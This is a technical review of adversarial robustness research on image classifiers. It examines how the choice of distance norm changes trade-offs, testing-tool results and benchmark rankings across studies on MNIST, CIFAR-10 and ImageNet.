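Both theorems are about invented data. Tramèr and Boneh chose their two radii to suit the features of their model, and wrote that results for such simple distributions do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still calls the existence of mutually exclusive perturbations "a fundamental limitation" on training against many attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's own experiments show that this claim is too strong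 for real pictures.

### What the 2019 experiments found

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on adversarial examples from one norm at a time, and then on all the norms together, using whichever attack did the most damage to each training picture. They tested each network on 1,000 pictures. The robust accuracies on MNIST were:

| Attacks used in training | L∞, radius 0.3 | L1, radius 10 | L2, radius 2 | All three at once |
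|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

A picture counts in the last column only if the network withstands the attacks in every norm. If there were no trade-off, a single network could have scored up to 71.8%, the best result for the hardest norm. The jointly trained network scored 52.4%.

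Part of this shortfall came from the attacks used in training. The L∞-trained network's first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, and an L∞ attack limited to 0.3 cannot raise them above that threshold. L1 and L2 attacks can, but the gradient at a black pixel is almost zero, so attacks that follow the gradient cannot find which pixels to raise. Against such an L2 attack, the network's robust accuracy seemed to be 78.1%. A gradient-free attack reduced it to 14.0%. A tester who had run only the first attack would have concluded that L∞ training also protects against L2. The jointly trained networks learned the same threshold, which kept the L1 and L2 attacks used in training from finding their weaknesses.

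On CIFAR-10 the conflict was milder. Tramèr and Boneh used an L∞ radius of 4/255 and an L1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8, both smaller than usual. The L∞-trained network scored 71.0% under L∞ and 16.4% under L1, while the L1-trained network scored 53.4% and 66.2%. The jointly trained network scored 65.7% and 62.5%, and withstood both attacks on 61.1% of the pictures. Its two scores total 128%, well over the theorem's 100% limit for the invented data. Photographs must therefore contain some features that survive both attacks at these radii.

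Later training methods have improved on these results. In 2021 Croce and Hein briefly retrained a large CIFAR-10 network, originally trained against L∞ attacks, on L1 and L∞ attacks in turn. At the usual radii, the share of images on which it withstood all three of L1, L2 and L∞ attacks rose from 8.1% to 51.2%. Its accuracy under L∞ attacks alone fell from 65.6% to 54.3%, so the trade-off shrank but did not disappear. *S2O* (2026) reports a further improvement in this combined accuracy on CIFAR-10.

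### When a new norm reorders two classifiers

A tester who only wants to know which of two networks is more robust might hope that the norm does not affect the answer. For a single linear classifier, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* proves that a change of norm does nothing except stretch or squeeze the robustness curve sideways. The distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights w:

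distance in Lp = |score(x)| / ‖w‖_q

Changing the norm affects only the divisor, which is the same for every input. All distances grow or shrink by the same factor, so the inputs that are easiest to attack in one norm are also the easiest in the others.

But two linear classifiers can have different factors, and then their order can change. Suppose the inputs are (1, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔) for one label and (−1, −⅔, −⅔, −⅔) for the other. Classifier A uses only the first value, so its weights are (1, 0, 0, 0) and its score has size 1. Classifier B adds all four values, so its weights are (1, 1, 1, 1) and its score has size 3.

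| Norm | Distance to A's boundary | Distance to B's boundary | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 0.75 | A |
| L2 | 1 | 1.5 | B |
| L1 | 1 | 3 | B |

At an L∞ radius of 0.9, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 0%, but at an L2 radius of 1.2 the scores are reversed. Risse and colleagues give a subtler example, in which one of two linear classifiers is better at every radius under L∞, but under L2 their curves cross and the other is better over a range of radii. If both classifiers had the same factor, for instance because B used the same weights as A in a different order, changing the norm would stretch both curves by the same amount, and the better classifier at one radius would still be better at the corresponding radius in the new norm.

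When a classifier's boundary is curved, changing the norm can change the shape of the curve of robust accuracy against radius, as well as stretch it. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* uses a classifier of two input values whose boundary is a parabola, and a set of points that all lie at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. Under L2, robust accuracy stays at 100% until the radius reaches 1 and then drops straight to 0%. Under L1 and L∞, the same points lie at various distances, depending on the slope of the parabola near them, so robust accuracy falls in several steps. With a different set of points and the same parabola, the three curves are almost identical. Whether the norm matters for a network therefore depends on where the inputs lie as well as on the shape of the boundary.

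Changing the norm can also change which of two trained networks is more robust, but it doesn't always. On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found that a network trained for L2 was more robust than one trained for all Lp norms at an L∞ radius of 2/255, but less robust at an L2 radius of 0.1. A third network, trained for L∞, had better curves than both under either norm.

### Why the theorems do not rank the norms

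The trade-off theorem is symmetrical between L∞ and L1. A tester who used only L∞ would approve the classifier that reads x₀ and miss its weakness to one large change, while one who used only L1 would approve the classifier that sums the weak features and miss its weakness to many small changes. Which mistake is worse depends on the changes the classifier will meet in use, such as a dead pixel in a camera or a slight shift in the lighting, which are not part of the theorem. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) used a toy example about classifying sport balls to reach the same view, that there is "no universal answer" to which norm to use because it depends strongly on the application.

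Any direct comparison of norms also needs a rule for matching their radii, and that rule can determine the result in advance. The 2015 paper noted that one way of matching them is unfair to L2 and another is unfair to L∞. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) set the L2 radius to √n times the L∞ radius "to ensure fair comparison". On CIFAR-10, this rule would turn an L∞ radius of 8/255 into an L2 radius of 1.74. The L2 ball would then contain the entire L∞ ball, so the best L2 attack would do at least as much damage as the best L∞ attack on any network. If both radii were 8/255, the L∞ ball would contain the L2 ball, and the reverse would hold. For the same L∞ radius, balls of equal volume would require an L2 radius of about 0.84, and the radius commonly used is 0.5. At either L2 radius, neither ball contains the other, so which attack does more damage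 depends on the network.

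## What happens when the same tool is run with a different norm

When Sun and colleagues ran DeepConcolic with both L∞ and L0, the failure rate was 26 times as high with L∞ as with L0 on one set of pictures, and 7 times as high with L0 as with L∞ on another. But the runs differed in more than the norm.

### DeepConcolic under L∞ and L0

DeepConcolic repeatedly picks the unmet coverage requirement that an existing test comes closest to meeting, solves for a new picture that meets it, and checks how far that picture is from those with known labels. For neuron coverage, the chosen requirement is to activate the inactive neuron whose weighted sum is nearest to turning positive, after rescaling to make the layers comparable. If the new picture is too far away, DeepConcolic tries again until its budget runs out, then records the requirement as failed. A test in the finished suite counts as an adversarial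 example if the network's answer differs from its answer on the nearest labelled picture.

Sun and colleagues tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with a time limit of 12 hours. Besides neuron coverage, they used two other criteria. Boundary coverage requires tests that push a neuron's value above an upper bound or below a lower one. Sign-sign coverage, a form of MC/DC, requires pairs of tests in which switching one neuron on or off also switches a neuron in the next layer, while the rest of the first neuron's layer stays as it was. The percentages of adversarial examples were:

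| Criterion | Pictures | L∞ | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | MNIST | 13.93% | 0.53% |
| Neuron coverage | CIFAR-10 | 0.79% | 5.59% |
| Boundary coverage | MNIST | 0.20% | 0.09% |
| Boundary coverage | CIFAR-10 | 7.71% | 4.13% |
| Sign-sign coverage | MNIST | 0.02% | not reported |
| Sign-sign coverage | CIFAR-10 | 0.36% | not reported |

L∞ has the higher percentage in three of the four comparisons, and L0 is higher in the fourth, neuron coverage on CIFAR-10.

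The norm also affects which coverage criterion looks more useful. On CIFAR-10, boundary coverage exposed about ten times as many failures per test as neuron coverage under L∞, but neuron coverage did slightly better under L0. Neuron coverage started from one picture and boundary coverage from 1,000, but this was true under both norms, so it cannot explain the reversal by itself. Sun and colleagues concluded that researchers who design coverage criteria should examine them under several distance measures. The ranking of networks can also change with the norm, as Scionis and colleagues found when they compared models under all four norms.

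The coverage figures give little hint of these differences. On MNIST, the tests reached 97.60% neuron coverage with L∞ and 95.91% with L0, although the percentages of adversarial examples were 26 times apart. On CIFAR-10, coverage was 84.98% with L∞ and 98.63% with L0. (Whether higher coverage predicts more faults is a separate question.)

The failures also looked different. On MNIST, the L∞ examples gradually swapped black and white across the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, the L0 examples had scattered altered pixels, much like DeepXplore's black specks.

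### What else changed with the norm

The solver changed with the norm, from linear programming for L∞ to global optimisation for L0. The linear programme requires every earlier neuron to stay on or off as it was for the existing test, so it can only search a limited region around that test. It fails if no picture in that region activates the target neuron. The L0 solver has no such restriction. The lower L∞ coverage on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from this restriction rather than from how L∞ measures distance.

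The L0 solver comes from *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018). It tries a few brightness values for each pixel separately and runs the network on all the resulting pictures at once on a graphics processor. It then ranks the pixels by how much they help towards the goal, which can be a wrong label or an active neuron. Starting with the most helpful pixel, it applies the changes one after another until it reaches the goal, then undoes any that were unnecessary. This quickly finds a small set of strong changes, but the first set it finds may not be the smallest. Finding the smallest is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

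Ruan and colleagues also measured the neuron coverage their solver reached. Their CIFAR-10 figures match those in the DeepConcolic paper, but their MNIST figure for L0 does not, although the same six people wrote both papers. Ruan and colleagues give 98.95% for L0 on MNIST, while the DeepConcolic paper gives 95.91%. Both give 97.60% for L∞, so L0 reaches higher coverage than L∞ only in Ruan and colleagues' paper. The two L0 figures differ by 3.0 percentage points, which is more than the 1.7-point difference between the norms in the DeepConcolic paper. Neither paper explains the discrepancy.

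The choice of radius for each norm is another problem. Sun and colleagues accepted adversarial examples up to a distance of 0.3 in L∞ and 100 pixels in L0, and gave no rule for matching the two. Ruan and colleagues also set a 100-pixel limit in their solver, again without giving a reason. On MNIST, that limit allows changes to 13% of the image. A pen stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels long covers 60 pixels, so changing 100 could be enough to turn a 1 into a 7. The L∞ limit of 0.3 is common for MNIST, but it is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

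Different limits could have given different percentages. With an L∞ limit of 0.1, the MNIST figure for sign-sign coverage would have been zero, because the closest adversarial example under that criterion was at a distance of 0.1215.

Three further gaps limit what the results can show:

- One of the three criteria, sign-sign coverage, has no L0 results to compare.
- They reported percentages of adversarial examples but no counts. A norm with a lower percentage could still have exposed more failures if its suite was larger.
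- The networks were small. Those that Ruan and colleagues used to compare L0 attacks had four convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, and three ordinary layers. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled only 78.3% of the test pictures correctly.

A later demonstration of the tool has similar problems. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, ran DeepConcolic on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes:

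| | L0 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Layers covered | 3 | 1 |
| Attempts | 100 | 10 |
| Running time | under 1 minute | under 15 minutes |
| Tests generated | 92 | 10 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 0 |

The L∞ run was too short to establish that L0 works better. The L0 run's rate was 4 out of 92, or 4.3%, and at that rate, 10 independent tests would contain no adversarial example 64% of the time. Berthier and colleagues offered the runs as examples of how to use the software, not as a comparison of norms.

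Their running times show that speed depends on the solver and the task as well as the norm. In 2018 the L0 solver was too slow for sign-sign coverage, whereas here the L∞ solver was so slow that they limited it to 10 attempts and the first layer. They expected a commercial linear-programming solver to perform better.

The distances in the L∞ run are also not the smallest possible. By default, the 2021 version requires each new picture to differ from the existing one by at least a random amount between about 0.004 and 0.104, to widen the search. The tests shown in the tutorial have L∞ distances from 0.016 to 0.090, which may reflect this setting more than the network's sensitivity.

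### An experiment that would isolate the norm

Comparing L1 with L∞ would be cleaner than comparing L0 with L∞, because the same linear-programming solver can minimise both L1 and L∞. A tester could take a fixed set of seeds and target neurons, and for each pair use the solver to find the closest image in L1 and the closest in L∞. The constraints on the network would be identical, so either both searches would have a solution or neither would. Any difference in the failures would then come from the norm. Each search would have to start from the original seeds, because if new tests became starting points, as they do in DeepConcolic, the L1 and L∞ searches would soon be starting from different images.

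The experiment should also separate the norm's role in the search from its role in deciding which tests to accept. The tester could measure every generated picture in both L1 and L∞, then apply each norm's limit to each set of pictures. This would give four results, one for each combination of search norm and limit. If the percentage of failures depended mainly on the limit, the choice of search norm would matter little.

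The tester would still need a rule for choosing each norm's radius. One option is to show people the altered pictures and use the largest radius at which they still give 95% of them their original label. The tester could then compare how many failures the tool finds with each norm per 1,000 tests and per hour of computing, and repeat the comparison on several networks.

Adding L0 and L2 would require other solvers. The tester could run each solver with several computing budgets and check whether the gap between the norms shrinks as the budgets grow. If it does, part of the gap came from searches that had not finished.

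Another way to match radii is to choose, for each norm, the radius that lowers the network's accuracy to the same level. This avoids comparing pixels with brightness steps, but it fixes the number of failures in advance, so the comparison can show how failures differ between norms but not which norm leads to more of them.

### Varying p between 1 and 2

In their 2026 study of sparsity and smoothness, Eilers, Duhme and Jiang varied p in steps of 0.05. To match the radii by effect, they chose, for every network, picture collection and p, the radius that reduced accuracy to a third of its normal value. For example, if a network normally labelled 90% of the pictures correctly, they raised the radius until it labelled 30% correctly. They did this for ordinary networks and for networks trained on adversarial examples.

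In theory, p controls how strongly an attack concentrates on the most sensitive pixels. For a linear score, the size of the best change to each pixel is proportional to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1), where gᵢ is that pixel's entry in the gradient. If one pixel has a gradient of 3 and another a gradient of 1, the best attack changes the first pixel 3 times as much as the second at p = 2, 9 times as much at p = 1.5, and about 59,000 times as much at p = 1.1.

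Eilers and colleagues measured this concentration, or sparsity, in two ways. The Hoyer measure compares the L1 and L2 sizes of a perturbation with n entries:

Hoyer = (√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1)

The Hoyer measure is 1 if only one entry changes and 0 if all entries change by the same amount. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, treats the size of each change like a person's income. On a picture of 784 pixels, changing one pixel by 0.9 gives a Hoyer value of 1 and a Gini index of 0.999. Changing 100 pixels by 0.05 each gives 0.67 and 0.87. Unlike L0, both measures give little weight to pixels that change only slightly.

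Eilers and colleagues also introduced three measures of smoothness. Two of them smooth the perturbation and record how much it changes, since smoothing barely alters a pattern that is already smooth. One uses Gaussian blur, and the other filters out the high frequencies that carry fine detail. Each combines the results for ten strengths of smoothing, giving the strongest the least weight. The third measure predicts each pixel's value from the values and slopes around it and takes the L2 norm of the errors.

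As p rose from 1 to 2, the perturbations generally became smoother and less sparse. Smoothness stopped improving at about p = 1.4, and sparsity fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8. To choose the best p, Eilers and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, gave each p the score of its worst measure, and picked the p with the highest score. The chosen values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5.

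This way of scoring almost guarantees a best p between 1 and 2. Smoothness is near its minimum at p = 1 and sparsity is near its minimum at p = 2, so each has a rescaled value close to 0 there, and both ends score badly whatever happens in between. If smoothness had risen and sparsity fallen in straight lines, the best p would have been exactly 1.5. The shape of the curves is better evidence, because it suggests that raising p from 1.4 to 2 loses sparsity and gains hardly any smoothness.

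None of the three smoothness formulas divides by the size of the perturbation, so halving every change would halve the measured roughness without altering the pattern. The radius varied with p, so perturbations at higher p may have scored as smoother partly because they were smaller. The two sparsity measures do not have this problem.

For convolutional networks, the best p was close to 1.3 and varied little, with or without adversarial training. Transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to each other directly, typically had a best p of 1.4 to 1.5 and varied more. For one transformer, Swin-T v2, the best p was 1.3 after normal training and 1.7 after adversarial training. When p was near 1, successful attacks on transformers had to change a large share of the pixels, and almost all of them after adversarial training.

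Even here, the attack changed along with the norm. Eilers and colleagues used L1-APGD at p = 1 and Auto-Frank-Wolfe, which works only for p above 1, at every higher p. To see how much the switch mattered, they also ran Auto-Frank-Wolfe at p = 1.01. On a picture with 3,072 values, moving from 1 to 1.01 alters the measured size of a perturbation by at most 8%, yet sparsity and smoothness both jumped between these two points. For most networks, L1-APGD changed more pixels than Auto-Frank-Wolfe did.

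They gave this switch as the main reason why sparsity peaked at a p of about 1.3 and not at 1. It cannot be the whole reason, because the same algorithm produced all the attacks from 1.01 upwards. Auto-Frank-Wolfe becomes numerically unstable as p approaches 1, so it may have searched less effectively there. A less effective search needs a larger radius to reduce accuracy to a third, and a larger radius can mean changes to more pixels. Any weakness in the attack therefore affects the comparison when radii are matched by their effect on accuracy.

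A tester who wants perturbations that are both concentrated and smooth has some reason to try a p of about 1.4. However, Eilers and colleagues did not measure faults or human judgements, and their results do not cover L0 or L∞.

### Limiting each pixel as well as the total

Another experiment avoids matching radii across norms. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept an L1 limit fixed and added a cap on the change to any single value (an L∞ limit). They tightened the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255 and measured how often three L1 attacks still succeeded. An L1 attack can normally reach its L1 limit by making large changes to a few values. With an L1 limit of 4 and a cap of 16/255, it has to change at least 64 values to reach that limit.

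On networks with ordinary training, the cap made little difference. Shirian and colleagues tried 18 combinations of attack, network and picture collection. In each of them, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less. These are the results for one of the attacks, L1-APGD, at the tightest cap that met this standard:

| Network and pictures | Success without a cap | Cap | Success with the cap |
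|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 16/255 | 92.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 97.4% | 2/255 | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 89.0% | 4/255 | 85.0% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 63.5% | 4/255 | 67.3% |

The attacks made up for the cap by spreading their changes over more of the picture. Shirian and colleagues measured the spread as ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals the number of changed values if all the changes are the same size. They also reran the attacks without a cap, using the same total L1 change as the capped versions. On the ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, the cap lowered the median of the largest change from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised the median spread from 215 to 1,770 values. Both versions usually fooled the network.

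For these networks, then, a norm that favours a few large changes would produce very different test pictures from one that favours many small changes, but the failures would often occur on the same seeds. On ImageNet, the uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of the pictures on which the capped one had succeeded. This overlap is partly expected, because the attacks succeeded on most pictures. A smaller L1 budget, at which each attack fooled the network on about half the pictures, would give a better test.

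The cap mattered more for some networks that had trained on adversarial examples. Two networks trained to resist L∞ attacks had learned to withstand small changes spread over the whole picture. L1-APGD kept less than 95% of its original success rate against them at every cap, including the loosest. A tester who allowed only small changes would miss some of these networks' failures. But the SLIDE attack kept at least 95% of its success against the same networks with caps of 64/255 and 4/255, so the cap's effect also depends on the attack. SLIDE's results are harder to interpret because Shirian and colleagues changed part of its algorithm when they added the cap.

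Two rows of the table show that an imperfect search can distort such comparisons. A cap only removes options, so a perfect attack could never succeed more often with one. Yet L1-APGD's success against ViT-B/16 rose from 63.5% with no cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped search must have missed many perturbations that would have worked. In a separate test on 700 ImageNet images with ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 appeared to raise success by 4 percentage points when the attack ran once, but by only 2 points when it ran five times. Part of the norm's apparent effect therefore came from an incomplete search, and the same could be true of DeepConcolic's results.

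Shirian and colleagues also tested the shortcut of running the attack without a cap and trimming the large changes afterwards. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, one attack succeeded 92% of the time when it searched within the cap, but only 47% when they trimmed its results. For another attack, the figures were 92% and 4%. A tester therefore cannot learn how a network behaves under one norm by trimming failures found under another.

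### Whether one attack can stand in for others

Running every attack under every norm takes a lot of computation. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli looked for groups of attacks that behave alike, so that a tester could run just one from each group, in their 2024 conference paper *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*. They used 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, which gave 22,200 altered pictures for each of two networks. They measured each altered picture in L0, L1, L2 and L∞ and with eight measures of image quality.

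For two attacks to belong to the same group, they had to pass three checks:

- A clustering algorithm had to put their pictures together on the basis of the 12 measurements.
- A model that had learned from one attack's measurements had to predict how often the other attack succeeded.
- A similar model had to predict whether two defences would detect the other attack. One defence was MagNet, and the other was Feature Squeezing, which compares the network's answers before and after simplifying a picture.

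The boundary attack and HopSkipJump, which both use only the network's final labels, were the only pair clearly similar on both networks. The fast gradient sign method and its iterative version grouped together firmly on one network but only partly on the other. Puccetti and colleagues found no reliable groups among the other attacks and concluded that leaving out attacks could compromise the evaluation of a defence.

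The elastic-net attack and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack differ mainly in the norm. They minimise almost the same quantity, but the elastic-net attack adds a multiple of the L1 size. Both fooled the network at least 99% of the time. MagNet detected 73% of the L2 attack's pictures but only 10% of the elastic-net attack's, and Feature Squeezing detected 78% and 2% respectively. A tester who tried only the elastic-net attack would therefore have a much lower opinion of these defences than one who tried only the L2 attack. The attacks also used different settings for the number of steps and for how confident the wrong answer had to be, so the extra L1 term may not account for the whole difference in detection.

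The failure to find groups may partly reflect how the pictures were measured. Puccetti and colleagues print the measurements of six altered pictures. In four of them, L0 is 3,072, which means that every value in the picture changed. One of the four comes from the Jacobian saliency map attack, which is designed to change only a few pixels. The L1 size of its alteration is 3.0, so the average change per value is about 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step. Most of these changes are too small to see and may be rounding errors, but L0 counts each one in full. A tester who uses L0 therefore also has to decide how small a change to ignore.

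## How rankings of models change from norm to norm

Testers can use a ranking to choose between finished networks, but each ranking usually covers one norm. *RobustBench* (2020) has separate leaderboards for L∞ attacks of radius 8/255, L2 attacks of radius 0.5, and common corruptions such as blur, but none for L0 or L1. It measures robust accuracy under L∞ and L2 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run one after another. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested 30 robustly trained networks under L0, L1, L2 and L∞, with 1,000 pictures for each network and norm.

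### From attack distances to a ranking

AutoAttack tests one radius at a time. Scionis and colleagues instead used minimum-norm attacks, which return the smallest distance they can find for each picture and so give the whole robustness curve. The attack frontier takes the best result for each picture x and network f:

d(x; f) = the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found

The pool contained seven attack programs, with variants that started from random points or aimed at a particular wrong label. Running all of them takes a lot of computation, so Scionis and colleagues built a smaller ensemble for each norm. They repeatedly made whichever change moved the ensemble furthest toward the frontier per extra query (one forward or backward pass through the network). They built the ensembles using 17 of the networks and checked them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles averaged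 98.9% for L1 and 99.6% for both L2 and L∞, where 100% means matching the frontier.

The defense frontier takes the most robust network for each picture:

d_def(x) = the largest d(x; f) among all the networks f

It describes an imaginary network that does as well on every picture as the best real one. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) compares each network with it:

DOI(f) = area under f's robustness curve / area under the defense frontier's curve

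In practice, d(x; f) here comes from the ensemble and not the full pool. A picture with distance d counts as a success at every radius below d, so it adds d to the area before averaging. The area is therefore the mean distance, and the formula becomes:

DOI(f) = mean of d(x; f) / mean of d_def(x)

The DOI needs no chosen radius, but it weights large distances heavily. Suppose network A fails on three pictures at distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0, and network B fails on all three at 0.8. The defense frontier is 0.8, 0.8 and 3.0, so A has a DOI of 78% and B has 52%. At a radius of 0.5, though, B is right on every picture and A on only one. A's advantage in DOI comes entirely from the perturbation at 3.0, which is so large that the original label may no longer fit the picture.

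Adding a very robust network to the benchmark can lower every other network's DOI because it raises the defense frontier, but it cannot change their order, since their DOIs all share the same denominator.

### Twenty networks under four norms

Twenty of the networks classify CIFAR-10 pictures. These are the DOI ranks of six of them:

| Network | Attacks used in training | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
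| C6 | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C10 | L∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| C11 | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The network C6 ranks first under L∞ but in the bottom half under every other norm. Its robust accuracy is 66.7% at an L∞ radius of 8/255, 62.7% at an L2 radius of 0.5, and 7.8% at an L1 radius of 12. These radii are not equivalent, so it is safer to compare different networks at the same radius than to compare C6's three scores. At the L1 radius of 12, C8 scores 51.7% to C6's 7.8%.

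C10 and C11 give the cleanest comparison in the table because both are ResNet-18 networks from the same researchers. C10 was trained on L∞ attacks and C11 on L2 attacks. C11 ranks three places behind C10 under L∞, but 12 places ahead under L2 and 14 ahead under L0 and L1.

The norm used in training accounts for much of the ranking. The top 11 networks under L∞ were all trained on L∞ attacks, and C11 is the best of the rest. Under L2, the top five are C8 and the four networks trained on L2 attacks.

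Rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Three of the 20 networks take the last three places under L1, L2 and L∞ alike. For the other 17, the DOI scores give these rank correlations:

| Norms compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| L1 and L2 | 0.89 |
| L2 and L∞ | −0.55 |
| L1 and L∞ | −0.65 |

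The negative correlations are partly due to the mix of networks. When a benchmark includes networks trained on L∞, L1 and L2 attacks, each group tends to do well under its own norm. Among the 11 networks here that were trained on L∞ attacks, the correlation between L2 and L∞ is positive but weak, at 0.30. An L∞ ranking is therefore a poor guide to the L2 ranking even for networks with the same training norm.

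C9 was trained on three norms but still ranked 15th under L∞. Its lowest robust accuracy at the usual radii for L1, L2 and L∞ is 36.0%, under L∞. C11 was trained on L2 alone, and its lowest is 43.6%, under L1. The two networks differ in other ways, so this does not prove that L2 training is better than training on several norms. But a network trained on several norms is not necessarily safer under all of them.

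Differences in attack quality are unlikely to explain such large changes in rank. At the usual radii, the ensembles lowered the robust accuracy of the 13 check networks on average by 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did under L2 and 0.6 points more under L1. Under L∞, AutoAttack did slightly better. Testers still need different attacks for different norms, however. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) found that the ranking of attacks carries over well between settings that share a norm, but not between norms.

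Rankings can also change when testers add a different measure to the norm. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) retested leading L∞-trained networks under both an L∞ limit and a second limit that was stricter in some directions than in others. One network, XCiT-L12, did better than its place on the L∞ leaderboard suggested. The test ran AutoAttack under L∞ first and then shrank the resulting perturbations to fit the second limit. Attacks designed for both limits often find more failures, so the new scores may be too high.

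### How much of the change comes from the radius

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten radii. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the radius varied. For example, C19 has a robust accuracy of 70.3% at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for C9, but C9 overtakes it at larger radii. Under L∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

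Some of these changes in ranking are unavoidable. At a radius close to zero, the ranking reflects accuracy on unaltered pictures. At a very large radius, every network scores close to 0%, so tiny differences decide the order. Even at an L2 radius of 0.5, six networks score between 62.2% and 65.6%. With 1,000 pictures, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the exact order of these six means little.

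The radius also affects how much the norm seems to matter. C8 ranks 16th at an L∞ radius of 8/255 and 14th at an L2 radius of 0.5, so changing the norm appears to make little difference at these radii. But by DOI it ranks third under L2, because it holds up better than most networks at larger radii. For the 17 networks above, the rank correlation between L2 and L∞ is about 0 at the usual radii and −0.55 by DOI.

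C6 ranks higher under L∞ than under L2 whether models are compared by DOI or at a single radius, but its exact places differ. Under L∞, it is first by DOI and third at a radius of 8/255, about one percentage point behind C4 and C19. Under L2, it is 16th by DOI and 13th at a radius of 0.5. A claim that a network drops by a certain number of places when the norm changes should therefore state the radii or say that it refers to whole curves.

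Researchers do not agree on the radii for ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) used an L2 radius of 2 and an L1 radius of 75, and all the networks in its main comparison did worse under L1 than under L2. The benchmark by Scionis and colleagues used an L2 radius of 3 and an L1 radius of 40, and its three networks from Singh and colleagues all did worse under L2 than under L1.

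### When the norms agree

The ImageNet results are the benchmark's best evidence that one norm can substitute for another. The three networks from Singh and colleagues, labelled I4, I9 and I10, rank in the top four under every norm. The rank correlation between L∞ and each other norm is at least 0.85.

This agreement is to be expected for two reasons. All ten ImageNet networks were trained on L∞ attacks, so the benchmark cannot show how they would compare with networks trained on other norms. The networks also differ greatly in quality. Under L1, the best five have DOI scores between 58% and 82% and the other five between 10% and 22%, so almost any norm would separate the two groups. The order within the stronger group still changes, with I2 falling from third under L1 to sixth under L∞.

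Singh and colleagues' own experiments help explain why their networks did well under norms that they had not trained on. They changed the stem, the first part of the network. An ordinary patch stem cuts the picture into separate squares, while a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually using overlapping windows. They also tried starting from a network that had already trained on normal pictures, and then adding heavy augmentation, which means altering the training pictures by mixing, masking or recolouring them. These are the robust accuracies of one small network, ConvNeXt-T, after training on L∞ attacks only:

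| Stem | Training | L∞, radius 4/255 | L2, radius 2 | L1, radius 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Basic | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| Patch | With pre-training | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% |
| Patch | With pre-training and heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Convolutional | Basic | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Convolutional | With pre-training | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
| Convolutional | With pre-training and heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |

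With basic training, the convolutional stem raised L∞ accuracy by only half a point, but it raised L2 accuracy by 11 points and more than doubled L1 accuracy, so testing only under L∞ would have shown almost no benefit. Heavy augmentation raised L∞ accuracy by about five points with either stem. It also raised L1 and L2 accuracy by about five points with the convolutional stem, but lowered both by about four with the patch stem. An improvement under L∞ can therefore come with a gain or a loss under the other norms, even when the training attacks stay the same.

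Another case of agreement comes from neuroscience. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) studied neural networks that predict how parts of the human brain respond to pictures. They searched for small perturbations that changed the predicted response as much as possible, using an L2 radius of 5 and an L∞ radius of 3/255. Results for individual voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scan measures, correlated at 0.97 between the two norms, although the order of the models differed slightly.

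This agreement makes sense for networks with ordinary training. If their gradients are about equally spread over the pixels, L2 and L∞ attacks will rank them in nearly the same order.

McNeal and Ratan Murty tested each robustly trained network only under the norm it was trained for, L2 or L∞. They therefore did not check whether a network trained for one norm was also stable under the other, the situation that produced the large reversals on CIFAR-10. The correlation of 0.97 also covers every voxel, brain region and person. Some voxels may respond more strongly than others under any attack, which would raise the correlation even if the two norms ranked the networks differently.

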